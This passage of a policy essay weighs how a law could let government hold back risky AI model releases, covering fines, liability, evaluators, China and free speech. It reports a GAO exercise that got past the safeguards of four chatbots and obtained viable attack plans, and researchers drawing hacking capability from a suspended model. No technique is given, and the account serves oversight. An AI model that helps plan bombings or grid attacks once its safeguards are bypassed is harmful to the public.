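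Car-safety law goes further and pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money the government collects in large cases. In 2021 Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer, received more than $24 million for reporting engine defects. A reward makes sense in AI because an employee who speaks up may lose shares worth millions. But a reward that depends on the government collecting a penalty does little for someone whose warning stops a release before anyone breaks the law.

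### Penalties and liability

A fine deters a company only if it is larger than what the company expects to gain:

fine > gain from breaking the rule ÷ chance of getting caught

If a developer would earn an extra $300 million by releasing a model a month early without the required tests, and has a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $600 million to deter it. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small.

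The same problem arose with General Motors. Car makers have five working days to report a safety defect, and the company missed that deadline by years. In 2014 it paid the highest civil penalty the law then allowed, $35 million, or about 0.02% of its revenue the year before. If the maximum were a percentage of revenue, as in the European Union, it would grow with the company. The maximum would still need a fixed floor, because otherwise a laboratory with no sales could not be fined.

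Liability makes a developer pay for the harm itself. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested that developers who instruct AI agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if those tests result in hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. This is a good rule for the 2026 break-ins because investigators could trace the attacks and the companies could afford to pay. It would also give developers a reason to secure their test environments without waiting for officials to write a standard.

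Liability is a much weaker deterrent in the worst cases, because a company that could cause $500 billion in damage can't lose more than it has. Nuclear law partly addresses this by requiring operators to carry $500 million in private insurance for each site and to contribute to a shared pool of about $16 billion after a serious accident. A similar pool for AI developers would give each some reason to care about the others' safety. But compensation is a poor remedy for mass deaths, so liability can support the power to hold a release but not replace it.

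### An agency that can read the evidence

The FAA struggled to oversee Boeing partly because the company understood the plane better than the agency did. An AI regulator would face a larger gap in expertise, since it would have to read safety cases, agents' records and test results written by some of the best-paid engineers in the world. During the Fable dispute, the federal testing centre examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That opinion would have been more useful before the government issued the order.

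Officials can check some claims without special access. In spring 2026 GAO investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, giving each a scenario that involved either an attack with an explosive device or an attack on the electrical grid. They got past the safeguards on all four in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, although its investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience. It acknowledged that it had run too few trials to compare the companies.

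A regulator could run surprise checks like these on every major model each year. It would need permanent technical staff, secure computers and the right to examine a version without safeguards to judge a model before release. Developers' fees could pay for this, as drug companies' fees do for drug reviews, but Congress should set the amount. The FDA negotiates its fees and review targets with the industry, which gives companies influence over the agency that judges their products.

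### Delay, cost and China

When Commerce suspended Fable, Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a strong argument against requiring perfect resistance to jailbreaks, which no developer can currently achieve. But it does little to undermine the case for a power to hold releases in general, because a law could base that decision on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do that other tools don't. Anthropic is developing a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would measure this added capability.

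Developers also delay models voluntarily. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for stricter rules on November 30 and pointed to their own recent pauses. A rule that applied to every developer would mean that none had to pause alone.

A hold has a downside for the public, because people who defend computer networks lose access to a model that could find weaknesses in those networks. Officials can reduce this harm by letting trusted defenders use the model during a hold, as they did with Mythos on June 26.

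The objection about China is more serious. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. A 30-day review would shorten that lead by about a seventh, at least for models on public sale. Even if every American model were reviewed, the lead would shrink by 30 days only once, because developers would continue their research during the reviews. American companies and agencies could also keep using a model under review internally, subject to any safety limits.

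A long approval process could use up the whole lead, so the objection is a good reason not to copy the FDA's timetable. It would be much stronger if the lead fell to a month or two. In tests after the suspension, Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could already reproduce what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable. Officials should compare a model with foreign ones before holding it, since a hold achieves little if attackers can download an equivalent.

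### Rules written by the largest companies

Large companies may accept strict rules because they can afford them and their smaller rivals can't. Large companies can also shape the details. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* points to a conflict of interest in Anthropic's draft bill, because AI companies could pay the evaluators who decide whether a model is dangerous. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the draft forbids tying the payment to the result. Evaluators would still depend on the companies for repeat business.

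High thresholds can protect small developers. The government can also protect the public from lenient evaluations by assigning the evaluators itself, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Companies could still lobby the agency for weaker standards later, so the agency should publish its reasons whenever it relaxes a standard.

### Free speech and licences for software

A developer could argue that requiring permission to publish a model is censorship. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code under the rules at the time. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting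 software that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the code did.

The government would argue that a hold also targets what a model does, such as breaking into a power company's network. That argument is fairly strong when officials hold a model because of its hacking ability. It would fail if they held a model because of its political answers, and it is less certain for open weights, which a developer publishes much as Bernstein wanted to publish code.

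Congress can reduce the legal risk by how it designs the hold. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system because the censor didn't have to go to court quickly and prove its case. If judges applied the same rule to AI, full approval before release would be hard to defend, but a short hold followed by a prompt hearing would have a better chance of being upheld.

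### Government misuse of the power

Officials could use the power to stop a release to punish a company they dislike. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with hacking abilities comparable to Fable's. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and linked it to the Pentagon's decision to stop working with Anthropic. This does not prove that Commerce acted out of spite, but the public could not rule it out because the order came in a secret letter with no technical findings.

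But the lack of a statute did not protect Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) warns that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option but to issue more private directives like the June letter. A statute could limit the grounds for a hold, require written reasons and give the company a quick hearing. It would also have to stop officials from using other laws to get around those limits.

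Congress should also require officials to test comparable models before they hold a model back because of a particular ability. If rival models have the same ability and equally weak safeguards, officials would have to restrict them all or explain publicly why one was different. This would make it harder to single out a company, and it would have forced Commerce to find out in June whether other models could do what Fable did.
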